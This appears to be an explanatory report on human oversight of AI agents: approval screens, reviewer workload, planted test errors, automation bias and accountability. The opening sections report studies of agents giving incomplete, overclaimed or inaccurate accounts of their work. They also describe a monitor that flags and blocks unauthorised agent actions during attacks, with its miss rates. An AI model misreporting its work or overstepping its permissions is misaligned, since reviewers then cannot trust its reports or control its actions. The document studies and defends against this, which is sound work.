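Agents' accounts of their own work are incomplete, though asking for one is the easiest way to fill an approval screen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with logs from 5,115 sessions and finds that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of the omission was unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But the agent chose what to include, which is a problem for a reviewer who sees only the report.

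Reports can also be wrong. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent may complete a task successfully and still misdescribe what it observed or what a file contains. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that overstate their work without being pressured to lie. It also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This doesn't mean that 23% of reports were false.

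*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example of how this misleads people. One participant used an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

In the four-screen study's design, a recorder outside the agent captures each tool call, the values passed and the effect, so the design doesn't rely on the agent's account. When the agent writes a new file, the recorder links it to everything the agent used as input, even if only part of the input ended up in the file. This can produce unnecessary links, but it keeps report.csv connected to the raw rows whatever the agent calls the file. Before an important action, a monitor compares this history with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation"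 or "unknown".

In a separate test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. With a complete record, it detected 86% of cumulative violations, but this fell to 60% without the links between files and 64% when part of the record was missing. The statement on the reviewer's screen will omit any violation the monitor misses.

The researchers also used the monitor to block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs containing an attack, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 runs without the block and in six with it. The block reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. Software should therefore stop the violations it can confirm, and the researchers suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person with a note of the missing evidence.

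The invoice company's approval screen shouldn't present the agent's word "verified" as a fact. It should take the old account number from the supplier file, the new one from the pending change, and the time and phone number of the confirmation call from the phone system.

### When a better layout only raises confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three user studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a long list of its steps.

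In the first study, people ran tasks with the ordinary display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

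For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new layout. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the relevant part of the log. The layout also listed assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new layout and 35 of 48 with the ordinary display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either layout, but accepted all 24 right answers with the new one and 22 with the ordinary one.

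When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new layout and 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, their confidence in their decision averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new layout, up from 3.6 with the old one. Both differences are rough estimates because there were so few participants, but the rise in confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague.

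The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. In the four-screen study, the statements were accurate, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the rearranged facts than with the log. A company should therefore reserve ticks for what software or a person has checked independently.

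The two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Rearranging the information raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points in one and four in the other, and neither gain is distinguishable from chance. The large improvement in the four-screen study came from adding facts that the plain prompt had left out. An organisation with a limited budget should add the missing facts to the screen before working on the layout.

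### Making the reviewer decide first

Another approach is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Some evidence suggests that the order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), people's ratings of products moved further towards an AI summary when they read it before other users' reviews rather than after.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether a screen can make people think for themselves. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. When people saw a wrong suggestion and its explanation immediately, they identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Designs that encouraged them to think first raised this to 27%, but people with no AI were right 49% of the time.

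One of these designs required an initial decision, another imposed a 30-second wait, and a third hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked to see it. The three did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the three designs made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a company can't rely on user satisfaction to choose its screen.

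People who decide first can still be swayed by advice they see afterward. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. They gave the two roughly equal weight in their final answers, whether or not the AI's estimate was better, and time pressure appeared to increase the AI's influence.

Other people hold on to their first answer too firmly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgements about fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right. For payments, holding on to a first answer too firmly is usually safer than deferring to the AI too readily.

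Berger and colleagues propose keeping the person's and the AI's judgements separate and asking a second person to decide when they disagree. In their data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It therefore suits a company that wants the highest overall accuracy better than one that wants to catch an agent's occasional errors.

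Asking reviewers to reflect isn't reliably useful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who had to identify an assumption behind the plan missed fewer errors than people who had to imagine a step failing, but neither exercise was clearly better than no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise.

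For a change of bank details, asking the reviewer for a fact would be better than asking for an opinion. The clerk could type in the account number that the supplier reads out over the phone, and only then would the screen show the agent's number and the software compare the two. This would also leave evidence for a later audit, which Mitchell and colleagues see as an advantage of having reviewers record their view first. The step would take little time for two bank changes a week, but a similar one for all 27 medium-sized payments might teach people to type without thinking.

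### One bank change, before and after

The reviewer's own approval limit and an escalation button also belong on the screen.

Suppose the email about the packaging supplier's new account also gives a new phone number. The agent updates the supplier's contact details, which it may do without approval. An hour later a clerk phones the number on file, as the policy seems to require, and the thief answers. Every step looks permitted. With a plain prompt, the accounts manager might see this:

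> The agent wants to update a supplier record.
>
> Supplier: Alder Packaging
>
> New account number: 55918024
>
> Status: verified by phone
>
> Approve | Refuse

A screen built on the four principles would show the same request like this:

> **Change where Alder Packaging receives its payments**
>
> **Instruction for this run:** "Process this week's invoices. Change bank details only after phoning a number we had before the request."
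>
> **Exact change:** Replace account 20417733 with account 55918024. Nothing else changes.
>
> **Effect:** All future payments to Alder Packaging will go to the new account, starting with £18,400 on Wednesday. The clerk confirmed this account on a phone number that the agent had copied from the email requesting the change.
>
> **Evidence:**
>
> 09:10. Email requests the new account and gives the phone number 020 7946 0182. *Open email*
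>
> 09:14. Agent replaces 0161 496 0117 with 020 7946 0182 in the supplier file. *Open log entry*
>
> 10:20. Clerk phones 020 7946 0182. *Open call record*
>
> **Missing evidence:** No record of a call to 0161 496 0117. No record of who owns the new account.
>
> **Your limit:** Suppliers paid up to £250,000 a year. Alder Packaging received £96,000 last year.
>
> Approve this change only | Refuse | Send to finance director

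## Staffing the review and testing whether it works

A screen full of evidence helps only if the reviewer has time to read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four screens, and volunteers using the best one took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, 400 approvals take about 3.7 hours of unbroken attention. That estimate is optimistic because the volunteers worked only in short sessions. They also found the best screen more tiring than the plain prompt, with average scores of 43.0 and 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire.

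### Setting a daily ceiling

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. A simple starting point is:

requests per day = minutes available for review ÷ minutes a careful decision takes

The second number should come from timing the decisions in which reviewers caught a mistake, not from their usual pace, which may already be rushed. In the programming study, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed a silent defect as on those where they missed it.

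If a careful payment decision takes three minutes and the accounts manager can spare an hour a day, the manager can review at most 20 payments a day. That hour should include breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, cites a study in which screeners' detection fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high. EU aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images.

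The invoice company's 49 weekly decisions would take 27 minutes at 33 seconds each, but more than three hours at an average of four minutes, which is more realistic if some require a phone call. Several people can share three hours a week. The danger is a busy day, such as the end of the month, when 35 payments might reach the manager at once.

### When the queue is too long

On that day, the manager has 15 payments over the limit. The software should hold them, and nobody should rush approvals to clear the backlog. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds the limit. The company could stop the agent from preparing payments that aren't due for a week and send urgent payments to a deputy with the same authority. If the queue is too long every month, the company should narrow what the agent may do or hire more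 reviewers.

A different agent might also need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 400 tasks a day, that would be 157 reviews for the first and 118 for the second. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

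*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that a surge of actions flagged by automated checks may greatly lengthen the time people take to review and fix problems, even if the flags are accurate. The ceiling therefore has to cover flagged actions as well as routine requests.

### Half a working week of reading

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

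The burden varies greatly between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the estimates from the study, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

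Reading the output without checking it would take an accountant there more than a 40-hour week, and an engineer more than the 168 hours in a week.

Much of this text probably doesn't need a reader, and few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic does. But the estimates show that employees can't follow a policy that simply tells them to "review all AI output". They will choose what to skip, and the company won't know what they skipped.

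Waiting agents also put pressure on reviewers. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in agent sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. A manager who measures how busy the agents are will want faster approvals. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they report emergencies. The invoice company should therefore sort its queue by amount and due date instead of by how urgent the agent makes a request sound.

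### Knowledge, practice and rest

Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad request, and long use of AI may weaken that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight requires. Some of their best evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

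That study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding of reduced brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity is a poor measure of whether someone can catch a bad payment. The evidence for agents is even thinner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the application of Bainbridge's argument to software agents an analogy, not a measured effect.

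Loss of skill is still plausible enough to justify precautions that take little effort. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people. For example, a clerk could match 20 invoices a week by hand before seeing the agent's matches. This would keep the clerk in practice, and any disagreement might reveal an error by the agent. The exercise matters most for new staff, who may never have done the work without AI. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and Hochstein worries that the industry will eventually run out of experienced people if it has no junior staff.

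A short return to manual work can also improve attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display during a flight simulation while they did two other tasks. People who took over the engine task for ten minutes caught significantly more automation failures afterwards than before.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its proposals have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

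| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rotate people between automated and manual work | Better monitoring in a flight simulation |
| Require breaks | Laboratory studies of attention |
| Have reviewers record a view before they see the AI's | Experiments with mixed results |
| Plant known errors | Long use in airport security |
| Practise regularly without AI to preserve skill | Evidence of skill loss, but no cited test of the remedy with agent reviewers |
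| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | None, a new proposal |
| Track whether the agent's writing style changes as reviewers tire | None, a new proposal |

Reviewers should also be independent of anyone who gains from an approval, and their own bonuses should not depend on approving. For example, an accounts manager whose bonus depends on paying invoices within five days loses money by refusing one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

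### Planting errors in the queue

An organisation has to test its own reviewers, because published catch rates come from other people doing other work. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The invoice company could run its test like this:

1. Someone outside the review team writes a set of bad requests based on past mistakes and frauds, and records in advance what is wrong with each.
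2. The team randomly divides them into two sets of similar difficulty.
3. Software puts the first set into the ordinary queue, one or two a week, and ensures that a planted request can't take effect even if a reviewer approves it.
4. The team counts a refusal or an escalation as a catch, and notes separately whether the reviewer gave the right reason.
5. A senior colleague rechecks the genuine requests that reviewers refused, to measure false rejections.
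6. The same reviewers judge the second set with no queue and as much time as they want.

Step 5 is included because a catch rate means little without the rate of false rejections. A useful test counts all four results described in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*: harmful items stopped, harmful items let through, harmless items stopped, and harmless items let through.

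The comparison in step 6 helps explain a poor result. If reviewers catch 45% of planted errors on a normal day and 90% in a quiet session with ample time, they probably have too much work. If they catch 45% both times, extra time won't help, and the company should look for missing evidence on the screen or gaps in reviewers' knowledge. Reviewers will probably guess that the quiet session is a test and try harder, so its result is closer to the best they can do than to what they would achieve with a lighter workload.

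The company should also plant some errors upstream of the review queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring how reliably the whole system catches problems, including gaps and failures in automated monitoring. Suppose the company plants 20 bad invoices in the agent's inbox. The rules send 15 of the resulting requests to reviewers and let the other five run, and the reviewers catch 12. The reviewers have caught 80% of the bad requests they saw, but the system as a whole has caught only 60%.

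### Planted images at airports

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener spots it, and show the screener the result. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners feedback they would seldom get from real bombs, which are rare. It also makes threats appear more often, which helps because people miss more of them when they rarely see one.

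*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% and 90%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

These rates are far above the 13.6% rate for Anthropic's testers, but screeners are trained specialists, and some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, the overall rate of 88% would mean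 they caught about 82% of the realistic ones.

Covert tests, in which people try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint, can produce much worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators in the United States succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, and the investigators could exploit any weakness they found.

Covert testing can fail too. In 2016 the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the Transportation Security Administration had found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable. Some airports had not submitted required test results for several years, and officials weren't systematically analysing the data for national trends. A company that plants errors therefore needs someone to check that the tests take place and to act on the results.

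### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%. But with only 50 errors, luck could easily have moved the result by several points. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests, runs from about 67% to 89%. The same measured rate becomes more informative as the test grows:

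| Errors caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49%–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67%–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74%–85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77%–82% |

A small test can't establish that reviewers catch nearly all errors, even if they miss none. For a company to be 95% confident that its reviewers catch at least 95% of errors, they must catch all 59 of 59 planted errors. For the same confidence in a 99% catch rate, they must catch all 299 of 299. At one planted error a week, the invoice company would need more than a year to reach 59. Planting ten a week among 49 genuine decisions would be faster, but errors would be so common that reviewers would be unusually alert.

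Even a small test can show that a review works very badly. If reviewers catch three of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 5% to 36%, so the company can be fairly sure that they miss most errors.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent and resemble the ones the company cares about. Fifty copies of the same duplicate invoice would give almost no evidence about whether reviewers catch forged bank details. Participants in the programming study also did far better on some defects than on others. An average can also hide a weak reviewer. If two people each receive 25 planted errors, and one catches all 25 and the other catches 15, the total is 40 of 50. The company should report results by type of error, and judge individuals only when it has enough data on each.

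### When reviewers recognise the tests

If the invoice company's planted emails always come from the same domain, or always arrive on the day the auditor is in the office, reviewers may learn to recognize them by those signs. The catch rate would then rise without reviewers getting any better at catching real fraud.

Planted errors are harder to recognise if the company writes new ones regularly and copies the format of genuine requests. Afterwards, it can ask reviewers which requests they thought were tests. If they caught 90% of the planted errors they recognised as tests and 40% of the rest, the lower figure is the better guide to their ordinary work. The company can also give some harmless requests the same superficial features as the planted errors, such as an unfamiliar domain, and see whether reviewers refuse those too.

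Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also start trying to score well on the tests instead of reviewing carefully. The company can reduce both problems by responding to early misses with changes to workloads and training before it considers discipline. Feedback is useful because people may not notice their own lapses. In interviews before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users had accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly and realised this only later.

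Planted errors cover only problems that someone thought of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends checking a sample of the cases that nobody flagged. This can uncover common mistakes but is a slow way to find rare ones. If one approved request in a thousand is harmful, a company would have to recheck about 3,000 approved requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one.

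### Warning signs in the records

Ordinary records can show where to look between tests. None of these signs is proof by itself:

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | They have stopped reading | Nearly every request is harmless | Plant errors |
| Decisions take less time than reading the screen | They skip the evidence | They had already studied the case, or one field settles it | Compare times with catches |
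| Nobody escalates | People fear causing delay or don't know whom to ask | No request exceeded their authority | Plant a request above their limit |
| Managers overrule every refusal | Reviewers have no real power to refuse | The refusals were mistaken | Have an outsider recheck them |

Reading time is the easiest of these to calculate. The detailed screen for Alder Packaging's new bank account has about 160 words, which take nearly 40 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A manager who approves it in four seconds almost certainly hasn't read all of it. But a screen left open for ten minutes doesn't prove that the manager was reading.

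Changes over time reveal more than single figures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether they take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often. A better agent would also produce some of these patterns, so a company that sees them should test its reviewers with planted errors before blaming them.

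### When to stop counting the review

The company should choose the catch rate it needs before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It let the agent propose changes to bank details on the assumption that reviewers would catch 60% of harmful ones. If they catch 12 of 30 planted changes, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 25% to 58%. That whole range is below 60%, so the company should stop counting the review as a safeguard.

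A result of 40 out of 50 would meet the 60% requirement, since the whole interval lies above it, but would fail a 90% requirement. If the interval includes the required rate, the company should keep testing and use the bottom of the interval in its risk calculations until it knows more. With an average loss of £200 per bank change, the expected loss is £66 at a catch rate of 67%, the bottom of the interval, compared with £40 at the measured rate of 80%.

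A review should also be disqualified if reviewers refuse planted errors no more often than harmless requests, which means they can't tell the two apart. The same applies if managers routinely reverse correct refusals, because the errors then go through even though reviewers caught them. The test should therefore follow each refusal until the final decision.

A law or company policy may require the approval button to stay. But the company should calculate its risk as if nobody reviewed the agent's actions, and block any actions that the company allowed only because of the review. For the invoice company, this means staff make changes to bank details themselves. The company can let the agent make those changes again after it has fixed the cause and its reviewers have passed a new test with errors they haven't seen before.

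## Who answers for an approved action

Even reviewers who pass a test will sometimes approve a bad request, and the log will show one person's name beside the resulting harm. Suppose the clerk phoned the thief's number, and the invoice company's accounts manager, who saw only the plain prompt for Alder Packaging's new account, approved it in six seconds. Two days later, the finance director released £18,400 to the thief.

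The accounts manager was partly at fault. Company policy required the manager to check that the clerk had phoned a number already on file, and the supplier's history was a few clicks away. But the manager had 60 requests that day, three times the ceiling, because the finance director had moved the deputy to another project. Other people had also made the mistake more likely:

| Who | What they controlled | How they could have prevented the loss |
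|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | Approval of the new account | Open the supplier's history and notice the changed phone number |
| Finance director | The manager's workload and the release of the payment | Hold requests above the ceiling, or ask for the call record |
| Chief executive | The decision to adopt the agent | Require a test with planted errors before launch |
| The agent's maker | The prompt and the default permissions | Show where the phone number came from, or require approval to change it |

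Any of the four could have prevented the loss, so one person's fault doesn't cancel another's.

The company normally still owes Alder Packaging the £18,400, because paying a thief doesn't settle the debt. In English law an employer is generally liable to outsiders for mistakes its staff make in the course of their work. The company can discipline the manager and might in principle claim the money back from them, but employers seldom make such claims unless the employee was dishonest. Banks in Britain must refund many victims of this kind of fraud, but the rule covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a company of this size would probably bear the loss itself.

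### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and bought it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to accounts that consider only their errors.

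Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. The technician could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish expects blame to fall on the operator when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene. Whenever someone clicks an approval prompt, they appear to have had that chance.

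A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how differently an inquiry and the criminal courts can treat the person in charge. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish notes that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

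In its final findings, published in November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board said the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to prevent complacency. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did, and it had removed the second person from each test car.

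Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, and Uber faced some consequences because it had settled with the victim's relatives. But only the driver was convicted of a crime, even though the inquiry had identified failures by the company that made such a lapse more likely. The invoice company's finance director made a similar choice by removing the manager's deputy.

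### When oversight rules protect the system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These rules assume that people can oversee algorithms reliably, but most of the evidence suggests that they can't. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore make a poor system seem safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the officials who adopted it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

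Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed the investigators and said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the police leadership and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

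Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider the score as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about errors and bias.

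Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it and decide better with it. The agency could run the first experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in a similar way.

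A company can adopt the main part of this without a public vote. The invoice company's board could refuse to let the agent propose bank changes until reviewers catch the required share of planted errors. A test before launch can become outdated when the provider changes the model, so the company would have to keep testing, as Green also recommends.

Green's evidence applies less directly to payments. Much of it shows people making decisions about defendants worse by overriding accurate predictions. A reviewer who wrongly refuses a payment usually only delays it, so an imperfect reviewer can still be useful if they stop enough fraud.

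### Two replies to Green

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees that human overseers are unreliable, since they may lack competence or have incentives to do the job badly. Laux recommends designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies limit officials instead of trusting them to behave well. Under Laux's six proposed principles, overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, be open to legal challenge and work transparently.

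The invoice company's approval table already limits each person's powers and sets expiry dates for permissions. Laux's principles would add a duty to give reasons and a way for suppliers to challenge decisions. They complement Green's proposal, since a company can demand proof before launch and still distrust its reviewers afterwards. But these principles of institutional design have not been tested as remedies, and the study of nurses' double-checking gives reason to doubt that collective decisions will help unless the approvers work independently.

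Another reply is that a named human decider protects the people affected even if the decider catches few errors. Green cites Binns' argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. A named decider can also listen to an objection. Suppose the agent recommends dropping a self-employed supplier for late deliveries, and a manager agrees without noticing that the company had given the supplier the wrong address. If the supplier can reach that manager and explain, the manager can reverse the decision.

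This protection works only if the supplier learns of the decision and the manager has the power to change it. Otherwise, naming the manager mainly gives people someone to blame. The protection also doesn't help with the stolen £18,400, because the thief has no reason to appeal and Alder Packaging doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. The company still needs a review that catches payment errors.

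### Which kinds of accountability make people check

Concentrating responsibility on reviewers might be unfair but effective if the threat of blame made them careful. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights. Some students also received instructions from an automated aid, and the researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. These students still followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

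*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces such errors. It did when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for their response time or how well they kept the aircraft on target.

In an experiment with professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance (*Automation Bias*). Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable. But those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, so this doesn't show that an employer can make people feel accountable.

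Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check AI advice more carefully. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who were told that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. One explanation is that a reminder of responsibility worries people without giving them something to look for, as a warning about errors does.

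Rewarding accuracy also had a limited effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In one experiment, AI advice made people 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement, which a reviewer does by escalating a request. Higher stakes did not significantly change this, though the advice lowered accuracy by about 17 points when stakes were low and 11 when they were high.

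*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is a registered experiment on how accountability for AI errors affects people's reliance on AI. It is due to end in December 2027.

### How to judge a reviewer

These results are a reason to judge reviewers on accuracy rather than speed. Holding people accountable for speed did not reduce automation bias in the 2000 experiment, and a target of 60 requests an hour also leaves the accounts manager less time to check each one. Whoever set the target should therefore answer for its effects.

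Accuracy has to include false rejections, because people can reject good advice to look independent. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with reason to worry about how others saw them followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their scores fell by 2.7 points. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but a rough calculation suggests the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. If the company praised every refusal and investigated every approval, its reviewers might start to refuse good payments for the same reason.

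The company should also judge a decision by what the reviewer could have known at the time. A manager who checked the call record and was deceived by a perfect forgery made a better decision than one who approved a genuine account without checking, even though only the first decision lost money. A reviewer should answer only for what they had the power to change, so the company shouldn't record someone who could only observe as the approver. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dinstein and Kim distinguish a person who may override a tool from one who may only observe and report.

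### What the approval record should contain

A fair judgement requires more than a name and a time. For the Alder Packaging change, the record could contain these entries:

| Entry | In this case | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen as it appeared | "Verified by phone", with no phone number | Which facts the manager had in front of them | Whether the manager read them |
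| Policy version | Version 7, in force since September | Which checks the company required | Whether anyone had explained them |
| Approver's authority | Suppliers paid up to £250,000 a year | That the manager had the right to approve | That the manager could recognise fraud |
| Time taken and queue | Six seconds, 60 requests that day | That the manager had no time to check the history after opening the request | Why the manager hurried |
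| Evidence opened | None | That the manager didn't use the linked evidence | Whether opening it would have changed the decision |
| Reason for refusal | None, because the manager approved | For refused requests, what the reviewer said was wrong | Whether that was the real reason |

The software should save the reviewer's screen at the moment of approval, because an investigator who reconstructs it later may include corrections made after that point. The company should also record the model version and the agent's permissions, and store everything where neither the agent nor the reviewer can edit it.

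A good record can count in the reviewer's favor as well as against them. In this case it shows that the manager rushed, but also that the screen left out the changed phone number and that the queue was three times the limit. A log with only the manager's name would not have shown the finance director's part in the failure.

Requiring written reasons only for refusals may prevent careless ones, but it also makes agreeing the easiest choice. Green mentions that the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its algorithm. The invoice company could make refusing easier by letting reviewers pick a reason, such as "phone number changed today", from a short list.

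### Executives and providers

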